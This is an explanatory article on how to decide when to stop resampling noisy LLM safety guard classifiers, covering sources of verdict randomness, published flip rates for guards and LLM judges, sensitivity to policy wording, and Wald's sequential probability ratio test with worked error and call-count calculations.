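# Sequential hypothesis testing for noisy LLM safety classifiers: when to stop sampling and decide

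## What a sampled safety verdict is and what has to be decided

A guard model is a language model that classifies a user's prompt, a chatbot's response or both as safe or unsafe under a safety policy. Companies that run chatbots use guards as filters. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners they should never mix and what would happen if they did. The operator's guard returns "unsafe" on the first call, "safe" on the second and "unsafe" on the third, though neither the message nor the guard has changed. The operator could block the message on a two-to-one vote, let it through, or pay for more calls before deciding.

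Statisticians call this kind of problem sequential because the number of observations is not fixed in advance, and after each one somebody has to choose between deciding now and collecting more. Good rules exist for that choice, but applying them requires knowing what a guard's verdict is evidence of, which is easy to get wrong.

### Two kinds of guard

Some guards, called label-only guards, give their verdict immediately. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In *SEALGuard* (2025), a filter for Southeast Asian languages, the first output token is the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and the program picks the most probable token. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reads Meta's Llama Guard 3 in much the same way, comparing the probabilities of the two words and setting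 the threshold at 0.5. Label-only guards need a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network), which yields both a verdict and a probability.

A reasoning guard writes before it answers. It produces a chain of thought, a passage in which it works through the policy and the content, and the label comes at the end. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such a model, which takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns its reasoning along with a conclusion. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes the process as a product of two probabilities:

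P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

The guard first draws a chain r given the item x, then a verdict y given x and r.

A reasoning chain can correct a guard model's verdict or make it wrong. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard that can work with or without reasoning. The training reward is +1.5 when the chain corrects a wrong verdict given without reasoning, and −1.25 when it overturns a correct one.

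### Where the randomness enters

The most obvious source is sampling. A program can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how even the draw is. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the program divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax. With only two possible labels the formula shrinks to

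P("unsafe") = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the score of "unsafe" minus the score of "safe". Take d = 0.69. At T = 1 the guard returns "unsafe" on two calls in three. At T = 0.5 the share rises to 80%, at T = 2 it falls to 59%, and as T approaches zero the guard returns "unsafe" every time. The guard's scores are the same in all four cases.

For a label-only guard this randomness is optional. The operator can read 0.67 from the forward pass, and drawing a thousand labels would take far more compute to give roughly the same number. A reasoning guard is different because the chain itself is a sample, often hundreds of tokens long, and an early difference in wording can change the reasoning that follows. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) forced several models to sample, at three temperatures with five random seeds each. On 100 test items, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, which gives a short verdict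 without reasoning, did not change. The accuracy of two models that reason first varied between runs, with a standard deviation of a little over two percentage points.

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove the variation on shared servers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab identifies this varying load as the main reason almost all hosted language models give inconsistent output. One remedy is code whose results do not depend on the batch, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt it.

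Rounding affects some items more than others. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other prompts and recorded how far each token's probability moved. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, because softmax is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A label-only guard with a cutoff of 0.5 can therefore change its answer on an item that scores 0.499, but not on one that scores 0.98. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks contracts against company policies at temperature zero, likewise found that repeated failures of simpler prompting methods were concentrated in ambiguous pairs of policy and clause.

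### The verdict probability

All these sources of variation feed into one number. Write p(x) for the chance that a fresh call of the guard on item x returns "unsafe". For a label-only guard sampled at temperature 1, p(x) is the softmax probability of "unsafe", give or take the rounding. For a reasoning guard it is an average over every chain the guard might write:

p(x) = Σ P(r | x) · P("unsafe" | x, r), summed over all chains r

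There are far too many possible chains to compute that sum. The program can read the probability of the final label after a single chain, but that probability is specific to the chain. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) cut chains off after each token and read the label probabilities at that point. On one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" started at 9% and reached 99% by the end of the reasoning. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's final scores were at zero or one. A score of 0.99 after one chain therefore doesn't show how often other chains would end in the same label. To estimate that, an operator has to call the guard again.

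p(x) depends on the whole set-up as well as the item, including the guard, the wording of the policy, the temperature and the treatment of failed calls. For example, the grading script behind *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) recorded a failed call as "safe", which biases the results toward "safe". Each call also has to be a new random draw. Sampling programs use pseudo-random numbers, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same seed under the same conditions reproduces the same output, so an operator who sends one seed thirteen times may get thirteen copies of a single verdict.

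### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An operator who has seen the verdicts "unsafe", "safe", "unsafe" can predict the next one only as well as the probability p(x) allows. If p(x) is 0.6, the next verdict is close to a coin toss even for someone who knows the guard perfectly.

The operator might instead ask which verdict the guard would return more often over many calls, which depends on whether p(x) is above or below 0.5. More calls settle this, quickly when p(x) is near 0 or 1 and very slowly when it is near 0.5. Greedy decoding does not settle it for a reasoning guard, because it follows only the chain built from the most likely token at each step, and that chain may end in "safe" even when most sampled chains end in "unsafe".

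The operator needs to know whether the message is harmful under the policy. A guard can return "unsafe" on 95 of 100 calls for an innocent chemistry question, and further calls then only make the operator more confident in the wrong verdict. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* had one judge model grade the same saved answers five times and took the majority. It states that this measures how repeatable the judge is, not whether it agrees with human labels.

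To use the guard's verdicts as evidence about harm, we need to know how often it returns "unsafe" on items people have labeled harmful and on items they have labeled benign.

### Two errors and three actions

A statistical test weighs a null hypothesis, which is kept unless the evidence against it is strong enough, against an alternative. For a safety filter, the natural null hypothesis is that the item is benign and the alternative is that it is harmful, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) frames moderation the same way. The filter then has two error rates: alpha, the share of benign items it wrongly blocks, and beta, the share of harmful items it wrongly allows.

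Because most traffic is benign, even a modest alpha means flagging many harmless queries. Chegini and colleagues give the example of a filter that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries, which degrades the service for millions of people, and they say real deployments often require a rate below 1%. Wrong allows are less common because harmful items are rare, but a single one may do far more damage. The operator has to decide how to trade one error against the other, because no statistical rule can make that choice.

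After each verdict, the operator can block the item, allow it, or call the guard again. Real systems offer more options. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), whose guard scores a response token by token as it appears, notes that "a probability per token is not yet a decision" and leaves the application to cut the response off, replace the rest of it, or send it to review. In *PGuard* (2026), a fast guard can pass the content it flags to a slower guard that reasons. These options all either end the process or extend it, so the basic choice is still between stopping and continuing.

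### A guard that is right four times in five

The examples from here on use a hypothetical "20/80 guard", which returns "unsafe" on 20% of calls for a typical benign item and on 80% of calls for a typical harmful one. Calls are independent, so one verdict on an item does not affect the next. If the operator acts on a single call, alpha and beta are both 20%. In a set of 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the filter then blocks 1,980 benign messages and lets 20 harmful ones through.

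This guard is noisy. Two calls on the same item disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), whereas Na found that two chains for the same text led to different verdicts in only 2.5% of cases. The 20/80 guard is best treated as a model of the doubtful part of the traffic. Using it also means making the generous assumption that all benign items share one value of p(x) and all harmful items another.

The familiar cure for noise is to fix an odd number of calls and go with the majority. With 13 calls the 20/80 guard errs when seven or more verdicts are wrong, and the chance of that is

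Σ C(13, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(13−k) for k = 7 to 13, which comes to 0.0070

where C(13, k) counts the ways of choosing which k of the 13 verdicts are wrong. The error falls steadily as the number of calls grows:

| Calls per item | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 13 | 0.7% |

At 13 calls, the filter blocks about 69 of the 9,900 benign messages instead of 1,980, and on average lets through fewer than one of the 100 harmful ones. But it uses 13 times as much computing on every message, including obviously harmless ones. The reasoning guard that Na timed on a single graphics processor took about ten seconds per verdict, so 13 calls in a row would keep a user waiting for more than two minutes. Running the calls in parallel would avoid the extra wait but use the same amount of computing.

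Many of these calls are unnecessary, because the majority cannot change once seven of the 13 verdicts agree. With the 20/80 guard, the first seven calls all agree on 21% of items. An operator who stopped as soon as either side reached seven would make the same decisions with 8.7 calls on average, and only 1.6% of items would need the thirteenth call.

Even waiting for seven matching verdicts is too cautious when the guard's verdict on an item rarely changes. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) drew four reasoned verdicts for each prompt in a set of training data, and on 85% of the prompts all four were correct. They treated prompts with two or three correct verdicts as difficult ones, close to the guard's decision boundary. The share of easy items may well be lower in fresh traffic than in training data, but a filter that makes thirteen calls per item would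 still make most of them on items that need only one or two. For a hard item, thirteen can be too few. If p(x) is 0.45, "safe" is the more likely verdict on each call, yet a majority of 13 comes out "unsafe" 36% of the time.

A majority vote over a fixed number of calls also ignores what the verdicts show about how hard the item is. Suppose the operator calls the 20/80 guard three times. When all three verdicts agree, they are wrong in 1.5% of cases. When they split two to one, as they did on the question about household cleaners, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, no better than a single call. The 10.4% in the table is an average over these two situations.

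## How often guard verdicts change on repeated calls

Published flip rates, which measure how often a repeated call on an unchanged item returns a different verdict, range from about 0.1% to 14%. Part of that range comes from differences in the models and items tested, and the rest comes from differences in how researchers count flips.

### What a flip rate counts

Take one item on which a guard returns "unsafe" with probability p. Two fresh calls disagree if the first returns "unsafe" and the second "safe", or the reverse, and the chance of that is

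2p(1 − p)

Many studies report this pairwise rate. Some instead report the minority share, which is the share of calls that disagree with the item's majority verdict. Over many calls, it approaches the smaller of p and 1 − p. Others count an item as flipped if its n calls don't all return the same verdict, which happens with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. An item with p = 0.1 has a pairwise rate of 18%, a minority share of 10%, and a 65% chance of being counted as flipped over ten calls.

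For a single item, we can also solve the pairwise formula for p. A rate f gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2f)) / 2, or one minus that, so a rate of 18% means p is either 0.1 or 0.9. The highest possible rate is 50%, which occurs when the guard is equally likely to return either verdict.

### Dedicated safety guards

Few researchers have published item-level flip rates for dedicated guards. The clearest figures come from Na, who tested GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that reasons about text and images before giving its verdict. Na sampled five reasoning chains per input at a "moderate" temperature, but did not state the exact setting or the number of inputs. Pairs of verdicts on the same input disagreed 7.8% of the time for images and 2.5% of the time for text.

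The guard's verdicts change more often on images than on text, and Na also found that the guard separates harmful from harmless content less well for images. Na measured this separation using a single number computed from the guard's internal state just before the verdict. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, text scored 90.9 and images 75.0.

In earlier work on the text-only GuardReasoner, Na found that resampling its reasoning chain changed the majority verdict on about 5% of inputs. Na argues that the guard has mostly reached its verdict before it writes anything. A simple classifier fitted to the guard's internal state at the end of the chain gave nearly the same confidence when Na applied it near the beginning.

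For other guards, the published figures are run-to-run changes in total accuracy, and it takes some algebra to get from these to flips. If verdicts on different items vary independently, each item adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of correct verdicts, which is half its pairwise flip rate. Over N items with an average flip rate f, the standard deviation of accuracy is therefore

√(f / 2N)

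Li and colleagues ran DynaGuard-4B, a guard that gives a short verdict, 15 times on sets of 100 items. Its accuracy varied by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point, which corresponds to a flip rate between 0.5% and 2%. The two reasoning models in the same test varied by a little over two points, which corresponds to a flip rate of 8% or more. These flip rates are rough estimates and probably too high, because the runs covered three temperatures and changing the temperature can itself shift accuracy. LPG-4B, the guard that Li and colleagues built, reasons in internal states instead of sampled words, and its accuracy barely changed even with sampling on.

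The formula also shows that a guard's total score can stay stable while its individual verdicts change. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The paper reports three runs of each evaluation, with greedy decoding and a server restart between runs. The guard's scores had standard deviations below 0.6 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, a flip rate of 5% would produce a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, because a correct verdict that turns wrong often cancels a wrong one that turns correct.

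### General models used as judges

There is much more data on LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to grade or compare outputs, though many of the studies don't concern safety. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models which of two good answers was better. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar task, first in a pilot and then on two full benchmarks.

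Two other studies used tasks closer to a guard's work. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models from four companies on mostly borderline items, chosen deliberately from safety, toxicity and other datasets. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

| Study | Judge | Items | Calls per item | Temperature | Flip rate | Definition |
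|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 50, then 10 | 1.0, then 0 | 13.3%, then 2.8% | minority share |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4.1-mini | 29 | 50, then 10 | 1.0, then 0 | 13.9%, then 7.9% | minority share |
| Ayyagari, pilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 10 | 0 | 6.4% | pairwise |
| Ayyagari, full | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,000 and 8,050 | 10 | 0 | 4.9% and 5.3% | pairwise |
| *Jagged Judges* | nine models | 100 per dataset | 10 | 0 where the model allows it | 1.1% to 11.7% | differs from a baseline verdict |
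| Weng and colleagues | five models | 200 to 500 | 3 | 0 | 0.7% to 6.8% | pairwise |

Yagubyan's figures come from calls that were not identical, because the program shuffled the order of the two answers between calls. A judge swayed by the order would show flips even if its output were deterministic. This may explain some of the flips that remained at temperature zero, including those on one question where GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly.

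*Jagged Judges* does not clearly define its rate of verdict changes. A worked example counts the share of trials that differ from a baseline verdict, which should be close to the pairwise rate. A table caption instead describes "any verdict change" across ten trials, and under that definition the same percentages would mean considerably steadier judges. The safety results are useful for comparison under either definition. When the judges chose only between safe and unsafe, the average rate across the nine judges was 3.2%, 6.4% and 9.0% on three safety datasets.

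The rate of changed verdicts varies far more between judges than between datasets. Ayyagari ran four judges on the same cloud platform, and on one benchmark Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2%. Weng and colleagues also found Haiku 4.5 the steadiest of their judges, at 0.7%. More capable models are not necessarily steadier, since GPT-5.6-sol, the one large model in that study, had a rate of 6.3%. Reasoning may add noise, as Grok-4.1 had a rate of 3.1% in *Jagged Judges* and its reasoning version had a rate of 11.7%.

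How often even a single judge changes its verdict depends on the text it labels. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, used Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0 to label chatbot responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. Some responses were character-for-character identical, so any difference in their labels came from the judge. Haiku gave different labels to the two responses in 0.44% of identical pairs written by Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those written by Qwen 2.5 7B.

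### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding does not remove the rounding differences between server batches. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, these differences affect only the few items on which the model scores two options almost equally. A long text, however, contains many such close choices between words. Larsen had two chatbots answer each prompt five times with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. A reasoning guard also writes its reasoning word by word, so its verdict can vary at temperature zero even when it chooses the label deterministically from that reasoning.

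Nobody has fully traced the causes in commercial services. Besides rounding, Ayyagari suspects differences between hardware versions and the routing inside mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and the choice may depend on other users' requests. Ayyagari's experiments do not separate these causes, and they may understate the variation because the platform could have reused stored answers for some of the repeated calls.

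Some models do not offer temperature zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the temperature setting. A direct request that includes it returns an error. The same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that forwards calls to many providers, but the model then samples at its default temperature. An operator's logs could therefore show temperature zero for calls that were sampled at the default. Microsoft's documentation, which the paper quotes, also lists token probabilities as unavailable for these models, so an operator cannot read even the probability of the final label.

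This causes trouble for an operator who counts on determinism. A support worker who replays a blocked message may see it pass, and a test suite may fail even though nobody has changed anything. A user who resends a message gets a new draw each time, so if p(x) is 0.9, five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one "safe". Storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical messages makes the filter consistent, but it also makes a wrong first verdict permanent.

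Temperature zero is also a poor setting for collecting evidence, because simultaneous calls may share the same server load and their verdicts may not be independent. An operator can estimate p(x) better by sampling at a nonzero temperature.

### A few items carry most of the noise

In Ayyagari's pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on all ten calls for 40 of the 50 items. All the disagreement came from the other ten items, where two calls on the same item disagreed 32.2% of the time. The headline disagreement rate of 6.4% is the average over all 50 items.

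The full benchmarks showed the same pattern. The verdict changed at least once for 13.5% of items on the larger benchmark and 12.5% on the other. Among these items, two calls gave different verdicts about 39% of the time. On the 5,000-item benchmark, the verdicts for half of these items split seven to three or closer.

The four judges in the study had very different overall flip rates, but on items where their verdicts changed between calls, their rates all fell between 34% and 40%. This suggests that noisier judges have higher overall flip rates mainly because they give inconsistent verdicts on more items. Dividing each judge's overall rate by its rate on those items gives the estimated share of items with inconsistent verdicts, which was about 0.4% for Haiku 4.5 and 14% for Sonnet 4.5 on the 5,000-item benchmark.

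An item with p(x) = 0.02 gives ten matching verdicts 82% of the time, so ten matching verdicts do not prove that p(x) is exactly 0 or 1. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 1,000 times at each of four temperatures on 100 contested cases under written rules. Half of the cases had flipped in an earlier test. At temperature 0.1, the paper classed 27% of the cases as "rock solid" and 23% as highly unstable. Raising the temperature tenfold increased the average spread of the model's scores by only a fifth, and the ranking of cases by stability stayed much the same.

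The paper concludes that most of the variation comes from ambiguity in the rules rather than from sampling noise. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because sampling has its largest effect when the model gives different verdicts similar probabilities. The safer conclusion is that verdicts are unstable on particular cases and that lowering the temperature does not make those cases less ambiguous.

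An average flip rate doesn't show whether flips are spread evenly across items or concentrated in a few. Suppose a guard has a flip rate of 2.5%, as Na measured on text. If the guard has a 1.3% chance on every item of giving a verdict other than its usual one, a majority of three calls would go against the usual verdict on about one in 2,000 items, and there would be little reason to call more often. But if 95% of items never flip and the remaining 5% are equally likely to get either verdict on each call, one call is enough for the first group, and no number of calls will produce a stable majority for the second.

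In general, if p(x) has mean m and variance v across the items, the average flip rate is

2m(1 − m) − 2v

Many combinations of m and v can produce the same average, so putting that average into the single-item formula gives the right p(x) only if all items are equally doubtful. Calling the guard repeatedly on each item in a sample shows how much p(x) varies among them.

### When the policy wording changes

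Because p(x) depends on the wording of the policy, repeated calls under one wording will not show how the guard would respond to another.

Weng and colleagues separated the verdict flips caused by rewording the policy from those that occur when nothing changes. They ran each item three times with an identical prompt to find the ordinary flip rate. Then they rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, by rearranging sentences, substituting synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 rewrites and counted a rewrite as equivalent only if all three agreed that it kept the same scope, exceptions, burden of proof and three other features. Subtracting the ordinary flip rate from the flip rate after a rewrite gives the extra flips due to wording.

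| Judge | Identical prompt | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash look almost deterministic when the prompt stays the same, but rewording it affected them at least as much as it affected the noisier judges. GPT-5.4-mini is noisier on repeated calls but less affected by rewording, and its 1.1% of extra flips from rewording could be chance. An operator who tests guards only by repeating calls could easily choose one that is more sensitive to wording.

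The judges did respond to the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

The authors called a flip explainable if the item was ambiguous, meaning that human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard, or if the rewrite had shifted the policy's emphasis. They called a flip unreasonable if the item was clear and the rewrite was equivalent. For the four smaller judges, 53% to 72% of flips were explainable, 18% to 43% were unreasonable, and the rest were borderline.

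Weng and colleagues treat 43% as an upper bound, since moving an exception to the front may change which rule stands out. Without those rewrites, 15% to 34% of flips count as unreasonable. These shares also include ordinary run-to-run noise. GPT-5.6-sol had no extra flips from rewording, yet 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. The clear items alone, with the noise subtracted, give better evidence of a wording effect. On these items, equivalent rewrites still caused 2.7% to 6.5% extra flips in the four smaller judges.

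Meaningless text can also affect verdicts. *Jagged Judges* added a random 64-character string to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, and the rate rose from 9.0% with identical prompts to 15.1% on the same dataset. Yagubyan compared two prompts that asked for the same judgment in different words, with 20 calls each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question, though some of those changes could be due to chance on questions where the verdicts were evenly split.

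An operator who edits a policy, even just to tidy it, should therefore expect p(x) to change on some items and measure the guard again. Results from someone else's policy are a weak guide. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from having the fewest extra flips among the four smaller judges to having the most.

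## The sequential probability ratio test applied to guard verdicts

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) replaces a vote over a fixed number of calls with a rule that determines after each verdict whether to stop.

The test came out of weapons trials in the Second World War. The US Navy compared pairs of projectile designs by firing a fixed number of rounds, say 1,000, and counting which design did better. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* says Navy captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer long before the last round. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then at a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, could not fully solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig had already given factory inspectors a limited answer in 1929, with schemes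 that took a second sample from a batch only if the first was inconclusive. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gave a general theory for deciding after each observation.

### The running likelihood ratio

The SPRT compares two simple hypotheses, meaning that each one fixes the probability of every possible observation. For the 20/80 guard, the null hypothesis is that the item is benign and each call returns "unsafe" with probability 0.2. The alternative is that the item is harmful and that probability is 0.8.

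After each verdict, the operator's program updates the likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(verdicts so far | harmful) / P(verdicts so far | benign)

The ratio starts at 1. An "unsafe" verdict multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a "safe" verdict multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The program blocks the item once Λ reaches an upper threshold A, allows it once Λ falls to a lower threshold B, and otherwise calls the guard again. Wald's thresholds depend only on the two error rates the operator is willing to accept:

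A = (1 − α) / α when the two rates are equal, and in general A = (1 − β) / α and B = β / (1 − α)

With both error rates at 1%, A is 99 and B is 1/99. One "safe" cancels one "unsafe", so Λ is 4 raised to the power of the lead, the number of "unsafe" verdicts minus the number of "safe" ones. A lead of three gives 64, which is below A, and a lead of four gives 256, which is above it. The test therefore reduces to counting verdicts and stopping when either kind is ahead by four.

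Suppose the question about household cleaners, which drew "unsafe", "safe" and "unsafe" on its first three calls, goes on as follows.

| Call | Verdict | Lead | Likelihood ratio | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | 1 | 4 | call again |
| 2 | safe | 0 | 1 | call again |
| 3 | unsafe | 1 | 4 | call again |
| 4 | safe | 0 | 1 | call again |
| 5 | safe | −1 | 1/4 | call again |
| 6 | safe | −2 | 1/16 | call again |
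| 7 | safe | −3 | 1/64 | call again |
| 8 | safe | −4 | 1/256 | allow |

Six "safe" verdicts against two carry exactly as much evidence as four against none. The final ratio means these eight verdicts are 256 times as probable for a benign message as for a harmful one. The probability that this message is benign also depends on how common harmful messages are, which matters when an operator sets the thresholds.

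### Why the thresholds limit the errors

Consider every sequence of verdicts that ends in a block. At the moment of stopping, Λ is at least A, so each of these sequences is at least A times as probable for a harmful item as for a benign one. Adding up all the sequences gives the same relation between the totals:

P(block | harmful) ≥ A · P(block | benign)

If α′ and β′ are the error rates the test actually achieves, this means 1 − β′ ≥ A · α′, so α′ can't exceed 1/A. The same argument applied to sequences that end in "allow" gives β′ ≤ B · (1 − α′), so β′ can't exceed B. Wald treated both inequalities as equalities and solved them for A and B, which gives the thresholds above.

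The argument works for any number of calls, as long as the test eventually stops. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that the chance of still being undecided shrinks at least geometrically with the number of calls. With the 20/80 guard, that chance soon falls by about 45% with every two further calls.

### The exact error and the average number of calls

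We can calculate the error rates of the lead-of-four rule exactly instead of only bounding them. If we swap "safe" and "unsafe" throughout any sequence that ends in a block, we get a mirrored sequence that ends in an allow. The original contains four more "unsafe" verdicts than "safe" ones, so for a harmful item it is 4⁴ = 256 times as probable as its mirror image. Blocking a harmful item is therefore 256 times as probable as allowing it. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the chance of wrongly allowing a harmful item is 1/257, or 0.39%. By symmetry, the chance of wrongly blocking a safe item is the same.

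Mathematicians know this calculation as the gambler's ruin problem, in which a player bets one coin at a time until winning or losing a set amount. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, state the general formula. If r = (1 − p)/p, the lead reaches −a before it reaches +b with probability

(1 − r^b) / (r^(−a) − r^b)

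Setting p = 0.8 and a = b = 4 gives 255/65,535, which is 1/257 again.

The average number of calls, or expected sample number, is the average lead at stopping divided by the average change in the lead per call. For a harmful item, the test stops at a lead of +4 with probability 256/257 and −4 with probability 1/257, for an average of 3.97. Each call raises the lead by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the test takes an average of 3.97 / 0.6 = 6.6 calls.

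A majority vote needs 13 calls to bring its error below 1%, to 0.70%. Reaching 0.39% takes 17 calls, because 15 still leave an error of 0.42%. The SPRT makes fewer errors than the 13-call vote with about half the calls. It also uses fewer calls than the version of that vote that stops as soon as seven verdicts agree, which took 8.7 calls on average.

The test saves calls by finishing early on the easy cases. Of the items that fit the assumptions in the 20/80 guard's description, 41% finish after four calls, 67% within six and 82% within eight. About 5% take more than 13.

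Other leads give other compromises:

| Lead needed to stop | Error rate | Average calls | Fixed calls for the same error or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 6.6 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.10% | 8.3 | 21 |

The leads for blocking and allowing don't have to match. Suppose an operator wants to block at most 0.1% of benign items and will accept allowing 5% of harmful ones. Then A = 950 and B is about 1/20, so the program blocks at a lead of five and allows at a lead of minus three. The actual error rates are 0.096% and 1.6%. Benign items need 5.0 calls on average and harmful ones 8.1, so this rule needs fewer calls overall than the lead-of-four rule if most traffic is benign.

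### Overshoot

The operator in the main example asked for a 1% error rate and got 0.39%. The ratio can only take the values 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on, so it crosses the threshold of 99 by jumping from 64 to 256. This excess, called overshoot, usually makes the test more cautious than the operator wanted. In a simulation with continuous data and error targets of 5% and 10%, QuantEcon measured actual rates of 1.2% and 2.2%.

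Overshoot can occasionally push one error above its target. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's thresholds guarantee only three things:

α′ ≤ α / (1 − β),  β′ ≤ β / (1 − α),  α′ + β′ ≤ α + β

With both targets at 1%, the first two bounds are 1.01%, a negligible difference. The bounds matter when one target is loose. Suppose the operator of the 20/80 guard wants α = 1.25% and β = 20%. Then A is exactly 64, a lead of three, while B is slightly above 0.2, which requires a lead of minus two. The test allows fewer harmful items than the target permits, but it wrongly blocks 1.47% of benign ones, above the 1.25% target. Using A = 1/α and B = β, which Fischer and Ramdas call the conservative SPRT, keeps both errors within their targets but requires some extra calls.

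Because the lead is a whole number, only some error rates are available. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, ran into this when matching SPRTs to round error levels in the symmetric case, and left those comparisons out of their tables. An operator who wants a 1% error rate could choose at random, for each item, between a lead of three and a lead of four. Choosing three 53% of the time gives an error rate of 1% and an average of 5.7 calls, but few operators would want to explain a random rule to a user whose message they had blocked.

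### What determines the number of calls

The calculation of the 6.6 calls used a general result, Wald's identity. If a test adds up independent steps with the same distribution and stops after a random number N of them, with a finite average, then

average total at stopping = average N × average step

This holds even though N depends on the data, because the decision to make another call uses only the verdicts already in hand.

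To apply the identity to any guard, take logarithms, so that the likelihood ratio becomes a sum. The average step is then a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q over verdicts v, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

It measures how much evidence against Q one verdict provides on average when P is true. For the 20/80 guard it is 0.8 · ln 4 + 0.2 · ln(1/4) = 0.83. If we ignore overshoot, the log-ratio at stopping is either ln A or ln B, and Wald's formula for harmful items is

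E(N | harmful) ≈ [ (1 − β) · ln((1 − β)/α) + β · ln(β/(1 − α)) ] / D(harmful‖benign)

For benign items, α and β swap and the divergence becomes D(benign‖harmful). With both errors at 1%, the formula gives 5.4 calls for the 20/80 guard. The true figure is 6.6 because the log-likelihood ratio overshoots the decision threshold. The formula matches this figure exactly with the achieved error of 1/257.

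The divergence falls quickly as a guard gets noisier:

| "Unsafe" rate, benign / harmful | Divergence | Wald's formula at 1% | Lead needed | Actual error | Actual average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 90% | 1.76 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.14% | 3.7 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.83 | 5.4 | 4 | 0.39% | 6.6 |
| 30% / 70% | 0.34 | 13.3 | 6 | 0.62% | 14.8 |
| 40% / 60% | 0.081 | 55.5 | 12 | 0.76% | 59.1 |

A guard that is right 60% of the time needs sixteen times as many calls as one that is right 90% of the time, so improving the guard usually saves more calls than improving the stopping rule. Stricter error targets add comparatively few calls, because the required number grows with the logarithm of 1/α. For the 20/80 guard, each tenfold cut in both error rates adds about 2.8 calls.

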